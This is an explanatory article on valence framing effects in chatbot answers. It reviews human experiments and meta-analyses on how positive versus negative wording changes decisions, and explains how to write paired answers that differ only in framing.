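# Measuring how positive and negative wording in AI answers changes people's decisions

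## What a framing effect is and where an AI answer can produce one

A framing effect is a difference in people's choices caused by how a fact is worded rather than by the fact itself. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the subject in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), and most later experiments have given people short written problems about medicine, money or consumer goods. A chatbot that helps someone decide may produce the same effect, because the large language model behind it (a program that learned to write from huge amounts of text) has to word the facts in some way.

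Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to have an operation. Of every 100 patients who have it, 90 are alive one year later and 10 are dead. The chatbot can use the positive frame, which names the good outcome ("90 of 100 patients are alive at one year"), or the negative frame, which names the bad one ("10 of 100 patients are dead at one year"). A reader can work out either sentence from the other by subtraction. Valence framing means describing the same fact by its favourable or unfavourable side. In a hypothetical case where 80% of users go ahead after reading the positive frame and 70% after reading the negative one, the framing effect is 10 percentage points.

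*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a similar experiment from 1982, in which McNeil and colleagues gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation. Some respondents read how many of 100 patients survive each stage, and others read how many die. More people chose radiation, which kills nobody during treatment, when they read the number of deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients at a clinic.

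Piñon and Gambara (2005) give a more formal definition in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*. They take two formally identical tasks, one worded positively and one negatively, and define the framing effect as the significant difference between people's responses to the two. The word "significant" is awkward because it makes the existence of an effect depend partly on how many people took part. For measurement, it is cleaner to call the difference itself the framing effect, whatever its size, and to report its uncertainty separately.

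### Three kinds of valence framing

By the late 1990s, studies of positive and negative wording had produced mixed results. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that researchers were using one name for several different things, and proposed three categories that most later work has kept.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and the wording changes how willing they are to take the risk. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, about a disease outbreak, one programme is certain to save a third of the lives and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Most people choose the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as lives lost. Researchers now test language models on similar problems. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six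 Large Language Models* (2026), each model read a scenario, could open a limited number of cards with more information, and then chose a safe option or a gamble.

Attribute framing changes how favourably people judge something by changing how one of its properties is described. In the standard example, from Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated minced beef labelled "75% lean" more favourably than minced beef labelled "25% fat". The gap shrank once people had tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth attributed this to direct experience diluting the label's effect, but someone deciding whether to have an operation can't get that experience beforehand.

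In goal framing, a message urges people to do something by presenting either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, and researchers measure which version persuades more people. In Piñon and Gambara's example, a leaflet can tell women that having a mammogram raises the chance of finding a tumour, or that going without one lowers that chance. Both versions recommend the mammogram, whereas the descriptions in the beef example need not recommend anything.

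A chatbot's answer can contain any of these. A user choosing between a fixed-rate loan and a variable one may get a risky-choice frame, and a user who asks for help giving up smoking will probably get a goal frame. But many decision questions have the form "should I do this?", and the natural reply reports facts about one option, such as how often the treatment works, how many graduates of the course find jobs, or how many buyers return the product. This is attribute framing, as in the operation example. This is a judgement about what such questions call for, not a count of real answers, but it fits with Isaac and Levin (2025), who concentrate on attribute framing in *Attribute Framing and Decision Making* because it is so common in everyday judgements and decisions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, also used this form in their test of high-stakes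 advice from language models. Each of their prompts describes a single proposed action, such as a treatment or an investment, with one probability attached.

The match is imperfect in two ways. First, refusing an operation has consequences of its own, and if the answer states them ("without it you will certainly go on living with the pain"), the user faces something closer to a choice between a sure option and a gamble. Second, in every attribute-framing study that Piñon and Gambara collected, from 1997 to 2003, people gave a judgement, typically a rating, rather than making a choice. A patient who reads about deaths might rate an operation a little lower and still have it.

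### What valence framing is not

Many changes to an answer could affect a user's decision, but only some of them change its valence. The table gives one example of each kind of change, all about the operation. The details about recovery and the five-year figure are invented.

| Change | One version | Another version | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence framing | "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year." | "10 of 100 patients are dead at one year." | Yes |
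| Emphasis framing | "Most patients can walk without pain afterwards." | "Most patients miss four months of work." | No |
| Tone | "Reassuringly, 90 of 100 patients are alive at one year." | "Sadly, only 90 of 100 patients are alive at one year." | Same figure, plus a verdict on it |
| Omission | "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year and 60 at five years." | "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year." | No |
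| Recommendation | "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year. Have the operation." | "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year. Don't have it." | Same figure, opposite advice |

Omission is the easiest of these to confuse with valence framing, since an answer that mentions only survivors also leaves out the dead. The difference is whether the reader can recover the missing number. A reader told that 90 of 100 patients survived can work out that ten died, but can't work out five-year survival from the one-year figure. In the lung cancer statistics, 90 of 100 surgical patients lived through the operation and its aftermath, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five. An answer that gave only the first figure would mislead far more seriously than one that gave all three as deaths instead of survivors.

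Emphasis framing, which means changing which facts a text mentions or stresses, accounts for most of what people outside psychology call framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports a review of framing experiments in political communication in which about nine in ten frames were of this kind and only one in ten kept the two texts logically equivalent. Some psychologists define framing even more broadly. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) includes any change in the structure or content of language that measurably affects the person who receives it. That definition suits a survey of how language influences people but is too broad for a test of chatbots, because a user who decides differently after learning about four months off work has responded to new information, which is normal.

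Researchers who study language models also use "framing" loosely. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews. They used another model to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a "framing change" whenever the two labels differed, which happened in about 22% of cases. The label could change because the summary dropped a complaint, softened an adjective or turned a failure rate into a success rate, but only the last of these is valence framing. The 22% therefore measures how often summaries change in sentiment, and we cannot tell from the labels how often models replaced one frame with its equivalent.

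### From the user's question to the user's decision

Positive or negative wording can enter through the user's question or the model's answer. The question may include a figure from a leaflet or a surgeon. The answer usually contains some advice and some facts in one frame or the other, and the user reads it before deciding.

Question-framing sensitivity is how often the model's advice changes when the user words the same facts differently. If one patient writes that 90 of 100 people survive the year and another writes that 10 of 100 die, the test is whether both get the same advice. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on seven models with pairs such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed within 32.4% of the pairs but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%, so the result depends heavily on what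 counts as a change. Tests that add more to the question than a switch between positive and negative wording measure something broader. *FramingQA* (2026), for example, slants the question itself, puts a slanted premise in front of a neutral question, or does both. Accepting a false premise is a real fault in a model, but it is a different fault from giving different advice when 90 survivors are described as 10 deaths.

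The frame rate is the share of a model's answers to a given question that use the positive frame. It depends only on the text, so researchers can measure it without recruiting users, by asking the model the question many times and reading the answers.

The framing effect on users is the difference in choices between people who read the positive frame and people who read the negative frame, when the rest of the answer is the same. Measuring it requires an experiment on people, but studies of model output sometimes assume it. Alessa and colleagues describe how a model's summary of a source text can change a reader's decision, but they measured only the summaries. They acknowledge that they assumed the effect on readers, based on older research.

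These quantities can come apart, as three imaginary chatbots show.

Chatbot A recommends the operation to everyone and always writes "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year". Its question-framing sensitivity is zero, so it passes any test of consistent advice, but its frame rate is 100%. If the framing effect on its users is 10 percentage points, about 10 more of every 100 users go ahead with the operation than would if the same answer gave the number of deaths.

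Chatbot B also gives everyone the same advice, but it repeats each user's wording, so patients read about survival or deaths depending on which they wrote about. If equal numbers of people ask each way, the frame rate over all answers is 50%, which looks balanced even though no user has seen both wordings. The frame rate therefore has to be calculated separately for each wording of the question, which here gives 100% for one and 0% for the other.

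Chatbot C always states both figures, so an inspection of its statistics would find nothing wrong. But it recommends the operation to the patient who mentioned survival and tells the one who mentioned deaths that the matter is uncertain. Real models make this kind of switch too. Nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues recorded were into or out of "uncertain".

### Description invariance

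Framing effects are considered a problem because they violate description invariance, the principle in decision theory that a person's choice should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions they get. In Tversky and Kahneman's words, "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They list invariance among four main assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and rank the four by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore circumstances in which every option turns out the same. A few had abandoned transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is never worse and sometimes better, had held up well. They describe invariance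 as accepted by everyone and so basic that theorists tend to build it in without stating it. For example, a theory that represents the operation as a 0.9 chance of being alive and a 0.1 chance of being dead does not record which of the two the doctor mentioned.

People could satisfy the principle by converting every description into one standard form, such as survivors per 100, before choosing, which takes one subtraction in the case of the operation. Tversky and Kahneman conclude from the experiments that people do not do this on their own, and they judge the resulting choices indefensible. Critics reply that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of frame, so sentences with the same arithmetic may not be fully equivalent.

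Chatbot C's advice violates invariance because it changed with the patient's wording. The users of chatbot A also violate it if their decisions would have been different after the other sentence. Chatbot A itself does not, because always writing "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year" is a habit of description, not a choice between options. If readers decided the same way after either sentence, this habit would not change any decisions. Whether a lopsided frame rate does any harm therefore depends on how strongly people respond to frames.

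## How large framing effects are in people

Researchers report the size of a framing effect either in percentage points, as in the operation example, or as Cohen's d, which also works for ratings. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

To compare studies, we need to convert d into percentage points. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, does this by first converting d to a correlation, which for two groups of equal size is r = d/√(d² + 4). If half of all respondents choose the option, the gap in percentage points is 100r, so a d of 0.60 means a gap of about 29 points, such as 64% against 36%. If a different share p of all respondents choose it, the gap is 200r√(p(1 − p)), so the same d gives only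 17 points when 90% of people choose the option. For ratings, the conversion gives the gap in choices we would see if the whole shift in ratings carried over into choices, which it often doesn't.

### The disease problem and prospect theory

The most famous framing experiment is the disease problem from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in classroom questionnaires. The students chose between two programmes to fight an outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. The first programme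 would leave 400 people dead for certain, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme, a framing effect of 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Readers who see "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while readers who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each one as a loss. Each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before, so the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. People also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should.

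The shrinking value of each further life is enough to produce the reversal. In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the value of a gain grows roughly as the amount raised to the power 0.88. They fitted that number to gambles over money, but it can illustrate the disease problem:

- Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93. The sure programme wins.
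- The certain death of 400 people is worth about −195, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths about −186. The gamble wins.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh about twice as much as equal gains. In this problem, loss aversion doubles the negative value of both options, so it doesn't change which one people prefer. Under the theory, people also give too little weight to the two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, which makes the gamble look even better.

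The theory predicts which option people will prefer but not how many will prefer it, as Kühberger points out, so the size of the effect has to come from experiments. It also applies only to options that differ in risk. Beef labelled "75% lean" is no riskier than beef labelled "25% fat", so the usual explanation of attribute framing is the simpler one that a favourable word brings favourable associations to mind.

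### What replications of the disease problem found

The direction of the 1981 result has held up very well, but the effect is smaller than first reported. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*) repeated thirteen psychological experiments in 36 samples of people. The disease problem drew 6,271 usable answers and gave an effect of d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with d = 1.13 in the original study. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples and varied between them no more than expected by chance. It was about the same size online and in laboratories, and inside and outside the United States.

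Heilman and Miclea list four studies, published between 1987 and 2001, that did not find the effect. A few such results are not surprising. The effect was also not statistically significant in five of the Many Labs samples, although nothing suggests that the people in them responded differently from people in the other samples.

Later studies found effects similar to the one in Many Labs. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) compared workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many academic surveys recruit, with members of a broader set of market-research panels. The effect was 33 points among the Mechanical Turk workers and 27 among the panel members, a difference that could be due to chance. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference to the effect. Kühberger's review describes an analysis by Im and Chen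 (2022) of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, which found an effect almost the same size as the one in Many Labs. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied the story, the numbers, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average effect of about 26 points.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) is the most recent replication. DeKay recruited 1,697 American adults. The sample roughly matched the census, but was more educated and had fewer people over 60. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, participants chose the sure option 76% of the time in the positive frame and 53% of the time in the negative frame.

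| Study | Sure option, positive frame | Sure option, negative frame | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Klein and colleagues (2014) | not converted | not converted | about 29 points, from d = 0.60 |
| *Online panels*, Mechanical Turk (2019) | 74% | 41% | 33 points |
| *Online panels*, market-research panels (2019) | 64% | 37% | 27 points |
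| Im and Chen (2022) | not converted | not converted | about 30 points, from h = 0.61, a measure similar to d |
| DeKay (2026) | 76% | 53% | 24 points |

The true effect for this kind of problem is therefore about 25 to 30 points, a little over half of what Tversky and Kahneman found.

DeKay was mainly interested in an asymmetry in the wording of the standard problem. The sure option mentions only the 200 people saved or only the 400 who die, while the gamble mentions both its good and its bad outcome. When DeKay described both outcomes of both options ("200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", or "200 people do not die and 400 people die"), the effect fell to 10 points. Earlier, much smaller experiments had suggested that it would vanish. More than half of the standard effect seems to come from leaving half of the sure outcome unstated. A sentence in a chatbot's answer that uses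 only one frame leaves out the same information.

### What the meta-analyses of risky choice add

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover more than the disease problem. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average effect of d = 0.31, or about 15 percentage points. A second, *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger and colleagues, 1999), covered only problems resembling the disease problem. Across more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 percentage points.

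Steiger and Kühberger (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*, reanalysed the 1998 data to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly significant results. They used p-curve, a method that estimates the size of an effect from the pattern of significant p-values alone. The correction raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.52, although such corrections usually lower it. Experiments published in 2016 gave 0.56. Steiger and Kühberger noted that both figures are close to the Many Labs result and concluded that there was "no replicability crisis there".

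The effect is real, but 0.52 and 0.31 estimate different averages. P-curve estimates the average effect among studies with significant results, according to *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research. When true effects differ between studies, the larger ones reach significance more often, which makes that average higher. True effects do differ here, with Steiger and Kühberger's estimates ranging from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design. The 0.52 therefore describes framing problems that produce larger effects, including the disease problem. For an untested problem, 0.31 is the safer guess, and even that may be too high if null results went unpublished.

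Almost all of these problems also offer two options with the same expected value. Someone with no good reason to prefer either option loses nothing by following the wording. A user who asks about an operation usually has other reasons for wanting or fearing it, so the wording has less influence on the decision.

### Attribute framing

When people in Kühberger and Gradl's experiments (2013) judged each option separately, the frame changed their view of the sure option but had little effect on their view of the gamble. Kühberger suggests that risky-choice framing may be a special case of attribute framing. If so, the disease problem partly tests how people react to a sentence such as "200 people will be saved". Such a sentence is closer to what a chatbot writes than the full problem is.

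The evidence on attribute framing itself is thinner. The minced beef experiments measured ratings, not purchases. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982) did measure choices, asking respondents to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between radiation and surgery. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% preferred radiation when the statistics counted survivors and 44% when they counted deaths, an effect of 26 points. Each treatment had a real advantage, radiation in the short run and surgery over five years, and a small influence can change a choice that close.

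Another experiment found even larger effects on choice. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* (2016), people chose between two drugs after reading how often scientists had replicated a finding, in positive or negative wording. In five of six versions, the share choosing one of the drugs was 35 to 51 percentage points higher with the positive wording. In the remaining version, where only 8% of attempts had succeeded, the gap was 8 points and could have been due to chance. Writing the rate as "2 of 5" instead of a percentage did not reduce the effect. Each version had only about 100 participants, and the drugs were unfamiliar, so people had little other information to use. Still, this result and McNeil's show that attribute framing can change choices as well as ratings.

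Reviews of many studies find much smaller effects. In 2011 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Framing of health information messages* by Akl and colleagues. The review covered 35 studies of attribute and goal framing, with 16,342 participants. For attribute framing, 11 studies measured persuasion, and positive wording had an average advantage of 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.37. That interval includes no effect, a moderate effect in the expected direction and a small one in the opposite direction. The one study that measured behaviour found an advantage of 0.09, and its interval also included zero. Akl and colleagues rated the evidence on persuasion as low quality.

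A meta-analysis of food studies by Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021), as reported in Kühberger's review, may explain part of the gap between the single experiments and the reviews. Across 25 studies, gain frames produced more favourable answers than loss frames, with an average d of 0.47. The effect was large for attitudes towards the food (d = 0.82) but close to zero for intentions to buy or eat it (d = 0.05). If chatbot answers work in the same way, experiments will find a large effect when they ask users how good the operation sounds but a small one when they ask whether users would have it.

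*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. In designs where each person saw only one frame, the average effect was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

In *What I say depends on how you ask*, Bloem and Rahman (2024) asked 3,931 people in Bangladesh whether they agreed with statements about mobile banking. Half read that it was easy to use and half that it was hard to use. Favourable answers were 21 percentage points more common with the positive statement, and the gaps for the other five pairs of statements were 7 to 18 points. But some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and that alone would produce such gaps. A patient who reads "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year" isn't being asked to agree or disagree, so these figures don't show how much framing would change the patient's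 decision.

### Goal framing

Studies of goal framing in health messages have found very small effects. Drawing on prospect theory, researchers expected gain-framed messages to work better for encouraging people to prevent illness, which is safe, and loss-framed messages to work better for encouraging them to detect it, since a test may reveal bad news. O'Keefe and Jensen tested both predictions in two meta-analyses, *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behaviors* (2007) and a companion on detection (2009). Across 93 studies of prevention, gain frames had an advantage of r = 0.03, which seemed to come mostly from messages about dental hygiene. Across 53 studies of detection, loss frames had an advantage of r = 0.04, mostly from messages about breast cancer. Each advantage amounts to 3 or 4 percentage points at most.

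Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) argued in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* that such averages obscure framing effects by combining attitudes and intentions with behaviour. They analysed behaviour separately in 94 published studies and found that gain frames encouraged prevention (r = 0.083). They found no reliable difference for attitudes or intentions, or for detection. O'Keefe (2013) disputed this. He compared 29 meta-analyses covering 13 ways of varying a message and found that the relative persuasiveness of two messages did not depend on whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

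It would also be odd, though not impossible, for a message to change what people do without changing what they intend to do. Across 16 studies of goal framing, Akl and colleagues found a difference in behaviour of 0.06 standard deviations in favour of loss frames, with an interval that included zero. That doesn't settle the matter, because the result pools different kinds of health behaviour. Even if Gallagher and Updegraff are right, their effect is at most 8 points.

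Newer work still gives the prediction little support. Kühberger's review describes a meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer by Ainiwaer and colleagues (2021), in which loss frames somewhat increased detection behaviour in the short run but otherwise made no difference. In a review of sustainable consumption by Florence and colleagues (2022), twelve studies favoured positive framing and ten favoured negative.

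In the largest single test, *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*, Dorison and colleagues (2022) showed messages in 48 languages to 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some messages described how precautions would protect people, and others, the loss-framed ones, described how neglecting precautions would endanger people. The wording had little or no effect on policy attitudes, intentions or information seeking. The loss-framed messages did make people more anxious, an effect that a test recording only decisions would miss.

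### What makes the effects smaller

Most of these experiments ask people to imagine a decision, and there is only weak evidence that real consequences would make them more careful. Kühberger and colleagues (2002) gave people framed gambles with real or hypothetical money, in small and larger amounts. The usual effect appeared with both kinds of money, but only for the larger amounts, since people chose to gamble with small amounts under either wording.

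*Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (Gächter et al., 2009) reports a field experiment on economists registering for a conference, who paid a lower fee if they registered early. Some received an email presenting the difference as a discount for registering early, and others received one presenting it as a penalty for registering late. Among PhD students, 67% registered early in the discount group and 93% in the penalty group, a difference of 26 percentage points. The choice involved real money, but it was only about when to register.

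The same experiment found no detectable effect among senior economists, which suggests that expertise helps, but it hasn't helped in other studies. Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal in the disease problem among university faculty and physicians, and the wording affected McNeil's physicians too. Kühberger finds that even skill with numbers makes little difference and thinking styles have no consistent relationship to framing. The senior economists may have been unaffected because conference fees were familiar to them, or because they cared less about the money. We can't assume that well-informed users of a chatbot are safe from framing.

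Competing messages more clearly reduce framing effects. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, gave people standard framing problems and then let some of them read the opposite frame or discuss the problem with people who had read it. Both greatly reduced the effect. This matters for chatbots because users often read other things as well. A patient who reads the number of deaths in a leaflet and the number of survivors in a chatbot's answer has seen both frames.

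Asking people for reasons has had mixed results. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had people list their thoughts about the disease problem before choosing. In the first study, with 170 participants, 71% chose the sure option in the positive frame and 55% in the negative. That 16-point gap is smaller than usual, but everyone listed their thoughts, so the study can't show that doing so reduced the gap. The frame may work by changing which arguments people think of and when, since those in the positive frame came up with more arguments for the sure option, and did so earlier. In a later study, the framing effect was weaker when Wall and colleagues steered people's first arguments.

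Kühberger cites an experiment by Almashat and colleagues (2008) in which forced deliberation reduced the framing effect. But LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* that people who had to justify their choices were about as susceptible to a single frame as anyone else. This may be because the frame influences which reasons come to mind, so the reasons people give already fit it. More thoughtful people gave more consistent answers mainly when they saw both versions and could notice the conflict.

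### Publication bias and the dispute over nudges

Publication bias can make framing effects look larger in print than they are. Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler (2011), in *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?*, reanalysed two meta-analyses from the study of judgement and decision making. Both showed signs of bias that may have led to substantial overestimates. The Many Labs estimate for the disease problem avoids this bias because the project reported every sample, whatever the result. Attribute framing has had no replication on that scale, so its published averages deserve more suspicion.

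A recent dispute about nudges shows how much an estimated effect can depend on correcting for publication bias. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options, and rewording is one of many kinds. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. After correcting the same data for publication bias, Maier and colleagues (2022) got 0.04 and Szászi and colleagues (2022) got −0.01.

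Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages are misleading. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero fits them only if a great many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do almost nothing, while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The correction models also imply that true effects vary widely, so an average of zero does not mean every nudge is useless. Counting only true effects in the predicted direction, Replication Index puts the average at 0.26 under Maier's model and 0.44 under Szászi's.

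The point about variation is a good one, but the last two figures can't predict what a new nudge will do. If nudges were as likely to backfire as to work, and their true effects were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive effects would still average about 0.4. We can use such an average as a forecast only if we know the direction of the effect in advance. We usually know it for attribute framing, because favourable wording rarely makes people like something less, but not for goal framing, as the split of twelve studies against ten shows.

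*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two organisations that design nudges for American government agencies. The nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the organisations' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute a large part of the gap to publication bias, made worse by small samples. Few of these nudges simply reworded the same facts, so 1.4 points is not an estimate of a framing effect. But the gap suggests that published averages for small changes in presentation may be several times too large.

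### What to expect from a chatbot's answer

The studies most comparable to a chatbot's answer are those in which people read a statistic about one option, in one frame, and then say what they would do. The reviews of health and food messages are therefore a better guide than the disease problem. In a chatbot's answer, the positive frame probably raises the share of users who go ahead by between 0 and 10 percentage points. This range is a judgement rather than a calculated estimate, and the confidence interval from Akl and colleagues alone would allow a larger effect. The effect could reach 25 points when two options are nearly tied and the user knows little else about them. It should be close to zero when the user has already made up their mind.

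The table uses observed gaps where a study reported them. The figures marked "about" were calculated with the conversion at the start of the section, assuming that half of all users choose the option. They are therefore close to the largest gap each effect size allows.

| Evidence | Reported effect | Percentage points | Fair prediction for a chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman | d = 1.13 | 50 | No. Replications find little more than half of this. |
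| Disease problem, Klein and colleagues | d = 0.60 | about 29 | Only if the answer sets a half-described sure outcome against an equally good gamble. |
| Disease problem and similar, both outcomes stated, DeKay | 25% v 35% choosing the gamble | 10 | Yes, if the answer compares a sure option with a gamble and describes both fully. |
| Risky choice in general, Kühberger (1998) | d = 0.31 | about 15 | As an upper limit for choices between a safe and a risky option. |
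| Surgery or radiation, McNeil and colleagues | 18% v 44% choosing radiation | 26 | As an upper limit for a close choice between two treatments. |
| Choice between two drugs, *Replication Rate* | six versions | 8 to 51 | No. The samples were small and people had little else to go on. |
| Attitudes to food, Dolgopolova and colleagues | d = 0.82 | about 38 | No. Liking something more is not choosing it. |
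| Intentions towards food, Dolgopolova and colleagues | d = 0.05 | about 2 | Yes, for everyday purchases. |
| Health statistics, Akl and colleagues | 0.07 (−0.23 to 0.37) | about 3 (−11 to 18) | Yes. This is the closest match, but a very uncertain one. |
| Moral judgements, corrected for publication bias | d = 0.22 | about 11 | Only for questions about right and wrong. |
| Prevention messages, O'Keefe and Jensen; Gallagher and Updegraff | r = 0.03; r = 0.083 | about 3; about 8 | Yes, when the answer urges the user to do something healthy. |
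| Nudges in government trials, DellaVigna and Linos | observed gap | 1.4 | No, since few were rewordings, but a useful check on larger claims. |

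## Writing two answers that state the same facts

Any other difference between two texts can easily swamp a framing effect of a few percentage points. A paired-output evaluation, which compares two model answers by their text or by what readers then choose, therefore needs an equivalent-fact pair: two answers that state the same facts and differ only in valence framing. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for an encouraging and a discouraging version of its advice about the operation, and gets these:

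- Positive: "The operation is a good option. 90% of patients do well, and most patients can walk without pain afterwards."
- Negative: "Sadly, around 10 in 100 patients may die within a year, and most patients miss four months of work."

The two versions also differ in emphasis, tone and recommendation, so if more users choose the operation after reading the positive one, the wording of the survival figure may not be the reason.

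### Starting from a list of facts

The safest method is to list the facts before writing either answer. An entry for a statistic should give the group of people, the outcome, the number who had it and the time span. For the operation, the list could be:

- Of every 100 patients who have the operation, 90 are alive and 10 are dead one year later.
- Most patients can walk without pain afterwards.
- Most patients miss four months of work.

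The researcher then chooses one fact to reword, in this case survival, and states the others in the same words and order in both answers. Both answers now mention walking and work, which removes the emphasis framing.

Zhang and colleagues built their test questions in a similar way. They recorded each of 240 situations as a set of fields, including the decision, the possible benefit, the possible downside and the outcome whose probability they would reword. Fixed templates then turned each record into 12 prompts, using four probabilities and three wordings. Only the sentence containing the probability changed, so any unintended difference between two versions had to be in that sentence. Templates work equally well for writing answers.

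Asking a language model to rewrite a finished text is riskier. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a model to reword decision scenarios, with instructions to preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. Someone could reasonably censor the first and leave the second alone. Another rewrite changed "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds a consequence. A language model used to check quality gave the rewrites high average scores for preserving the facts. When decisions change after rewrites like these, the new content may be part of the reason.

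### Finding the exact complement

Two descriptions are complements only if every patient fits exactly one of them. "Do well" and "die" are not complements, because a patient who is alive after a year but has a chronic infection fits neither. The positive answer should therefore count patients who are alive.

The two answers also give their figures differently. One uses a percentage and no date, and the other counts patients out of 100 over a year. A reader could take "90%" to mean the patients who leave hospital. Giving both figures the same denominator and time span solves this:

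- Positive: "The operation is a good option. Of every 100 patients who have it, 90 are alive one year later."
- Negative: "Sadly, of every 100 patients who have the operation, around 10 may be dead one year later."

Published tests sometimes use pairs that are not complements. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses positive and negative versions of patients' questions and describes them as semantically equivalent. "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" ask for the same information. But in another pair, one version asks whether studies show that a treatment is good and the other asks whether they show that it is harmful, and both kinds of study can exist. In a third pair, a friend says either that the treatment "worked great" or that it "didn't work". These opposite reports give the model different evidence, and only the positive one has an intensifier.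 The questions are realistic and useful for studying how a patient's preconceptions affect a model, but they can't isolate valence framing.

### Negated good outcomes and named bad outcomes

The absence of a good outcome is not always a bad outcome. An investment that doesn't make money may break even, so a 60% chance of making money does not imply a 40% chance of losing it. The usual solution is to negate the good outcome. Zhang and colleagues' negative prompts all do this by giving the chance that an action "will not lead to" a good result.

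Negating a good outcome can state the same fact as naming a bad one, but it seems to have a weaker effect. In DeKay's experiment, some participants chose between a fully described gamble and a sure option described only by its bad side. When the sure option used wording like "400 people are not saved", 35% chose the gamble, compared with 48% when it used wording like "400 people die". The gamble's wording also changed from saving to dying, so the sure option's wording may not explain the whole difference.

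A statistical model that DeKay fitted to the whole experiment supports the same conclusion. In this model, a description that names only the bad outcome has a score of −1, and one that only negates the good outcome has a score of −0.23. DeKay did not preregister this version of the model, but it also outperformed similar models on data from an earlier experiment.

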